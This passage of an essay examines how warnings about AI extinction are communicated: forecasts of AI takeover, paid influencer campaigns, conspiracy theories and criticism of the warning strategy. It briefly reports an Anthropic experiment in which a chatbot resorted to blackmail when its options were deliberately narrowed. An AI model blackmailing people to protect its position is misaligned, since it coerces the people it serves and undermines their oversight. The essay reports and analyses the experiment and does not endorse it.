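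Blunt warnings harm some listeners. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a dialogue with myself concerning eliezer yudkowsky* described spiralling after reading Yudkowsky and being "paralyzed by the fear". Critics also blame such warnings for violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That is thin evidence that the book caused the attack, and Lehane has an interest in critics being quieter. But people who tell a large audience that a few companies are about to kill everyone should expect someone to conclude that violence is justified, so they should say plainly and often that it is wrong.

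Putting a date on a warning adds another risk. Christiano's three years end in November 2029. If no AI has taken over by then, his forecast won't have been proved wrong, because he put the chance at only 50 percent and made it depend on how fast companies go. Newspapers will probably still remember him as a failed prophet. His forecast should lose some credibility, but less than that. Suppose development continues at full speed and a sceptic had put the three-year risk at 1 percent. Christiano would have given a 50 percent chance to what happened and the sceptic 99 percent, so three years without a takeover would favour the sceptic by about two to one. One such year would hardly count against Christiano's 10 percent estimate, because 90 and 99 percent are so close.

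The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets no deadline, so its authors can't be embarrassed by a date that passes without catastrophe. But critics can complain that nothing could ever prove them wrong. Advocates who want sceptics to take them seriously should probably risk that embarrassment and make dated predictions about events well short of extinction.

### Paying for an audience

For about a decade, wealthy donors paid mainly to persuade elite institutions. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research groups and grants, and many of the people they supported found work in laboratories, universities and government. The public heard much less, and in 2026 several groups tried to reach it by paying people who already had an audience.

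The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen online creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about novels. They had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, including jobs as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Ladish appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI, and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April.

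The British group ControlAI has the clearest figures. All the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views between them. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's popular science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. For comparison, paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's thread within five days, and nobody is known to have paid for those. (A post on X needs only to appear on someone's screen, so the two kinds of view aren't equivalent.)

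These numbers measure attention, not belief, and creators can easily increase attention in ways that reduce belief. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. Then 10 million people watched it. An essay on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) criticizes how Anthropic's figure of 96 percent for blackmail spread in headlines and short videos. The researchers had deliberately left the model no acceptable alternative, and few of the people repeating the number mentioned this. A viewer who later learns the missing context has good reason to distrust the next video.

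Money is the more obvious problem, because paying someone to give a warning confirms the motive critics suspected. On 5 September 2026, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder released a video called *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*. She said that a lobbying firm, which wouldn't name its client, had offered her a large fee and a finished script that specified the papers she should cite and the fear she should show. She refused. Nobody has traced the money, so her account doesn't implicate any particular advocacy group. But it made the statement "This is not a marketing stunt" harder to believe when Coxon resigned three days later.

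Huxiu reports that Build American AI, which opposes strict regulation, also offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found in November that companies or lobby groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles friendly to the AI industry, including some that attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention any payment. Model Republic has ties to the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, and it describes the payments only as probable. If the finding is right, people who dismiss warnings about AI because someone paid for them should also dismiss many of the reassurances.

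Advocates can reduce the suspicion by disclosing payments and letting creators disagree with them. Green accepted ControlAI's sponsorship and then told reporters that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which is decent evidence that the fee didn't buy his opinion.

The campaign has also brought back the bargain of 2015. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasts that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders all want the same thing, and they did endorse a shared declaration about keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. Many such allies don't share the fear of extinction. A broad coalition can pass laws that a small group with that fear can't, but the laws will address what the coalition's members agree on, which may be children's use of chatbots.

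### Answering the theories early

In June 2023, before most of these campaigns, Douglas Yeung, a behavioural scientist at the American research organisation RAND, predicted that conspiracy theories about AI would spread. *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) argues that AI suits such theories because nobody can fully explain its answers and because large companies and governments control it. False theories linking 5G to Covid-19 had already led people in Britain to attack phone masts.

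Yeung recommends giving people a true account before a false one takes hold. He would emphasise scientific and public agreement, warn people at the moment they meet misinformation, correct it repeatedly and calm the emotions that feed it. For the extinction warning, this would mean explaining who funds the speakers and what they stand to gain before an opponent does. Coxon gave a brief explanation of this kind, but many commentators still called his resignation a marketing stunt. Nobody knows how many more would have done so if he had not explained.

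The advice is hard to follow. Experts disagree about extinction, so an advocate who claimed a consensus would be saying something false that critics could expose. Calming people also conflicts with telling them that they may die. And a critic could use the same advice against the warning, by treating it as the false story that needs an early correction. Some of Yeung's suggestions would make matters worse. He proposes answering the idea that private companies control AI with a story about how personal computers gave everyone access to information. But private companies do control the most powerful AI, and a suspicious person who noticed that would become more suspicious.

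### Whether the warning should have gone out at all

One critic thinks these choices don't matter because the whole strategy has failed. He argues that advocates inspired the founding of OpenAI and its rivals by telling software entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and would be supremely powerful. Advocates are now telling governments the same thing, and he expects governments to respond as they usually do to a powerful technology, by developing it for their armed forces. He adds that advocates never explain why a slower race would be a more careful one.

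The last charge can be answered, because most advocates who want to buy time want it for technical research on alignment, which accumulates even if politicians learn nothing. The rest is more troubling, because part of it has already happened once. Yglesias found the same difficulty in the third *Terminator* film, in which destroying the laboratory only delays Skynet because armies that fear one another keep building. The renamed American institute leads a taskforce with members from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. The taskforce is meant to test AI for dangers to national security and to strengthen American leadership in AI, so an official could cite it as proof either that the warning worked or that the critic was right.

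A critic who blames Yudkowsky for encouraging people to build AI would need to show that his silence would have led to a better outcome. Computers were getting cheaper and language models were starting to make money, so somebody would probably have built them anyway, with fewer people studying how to control them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its conduct, has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.
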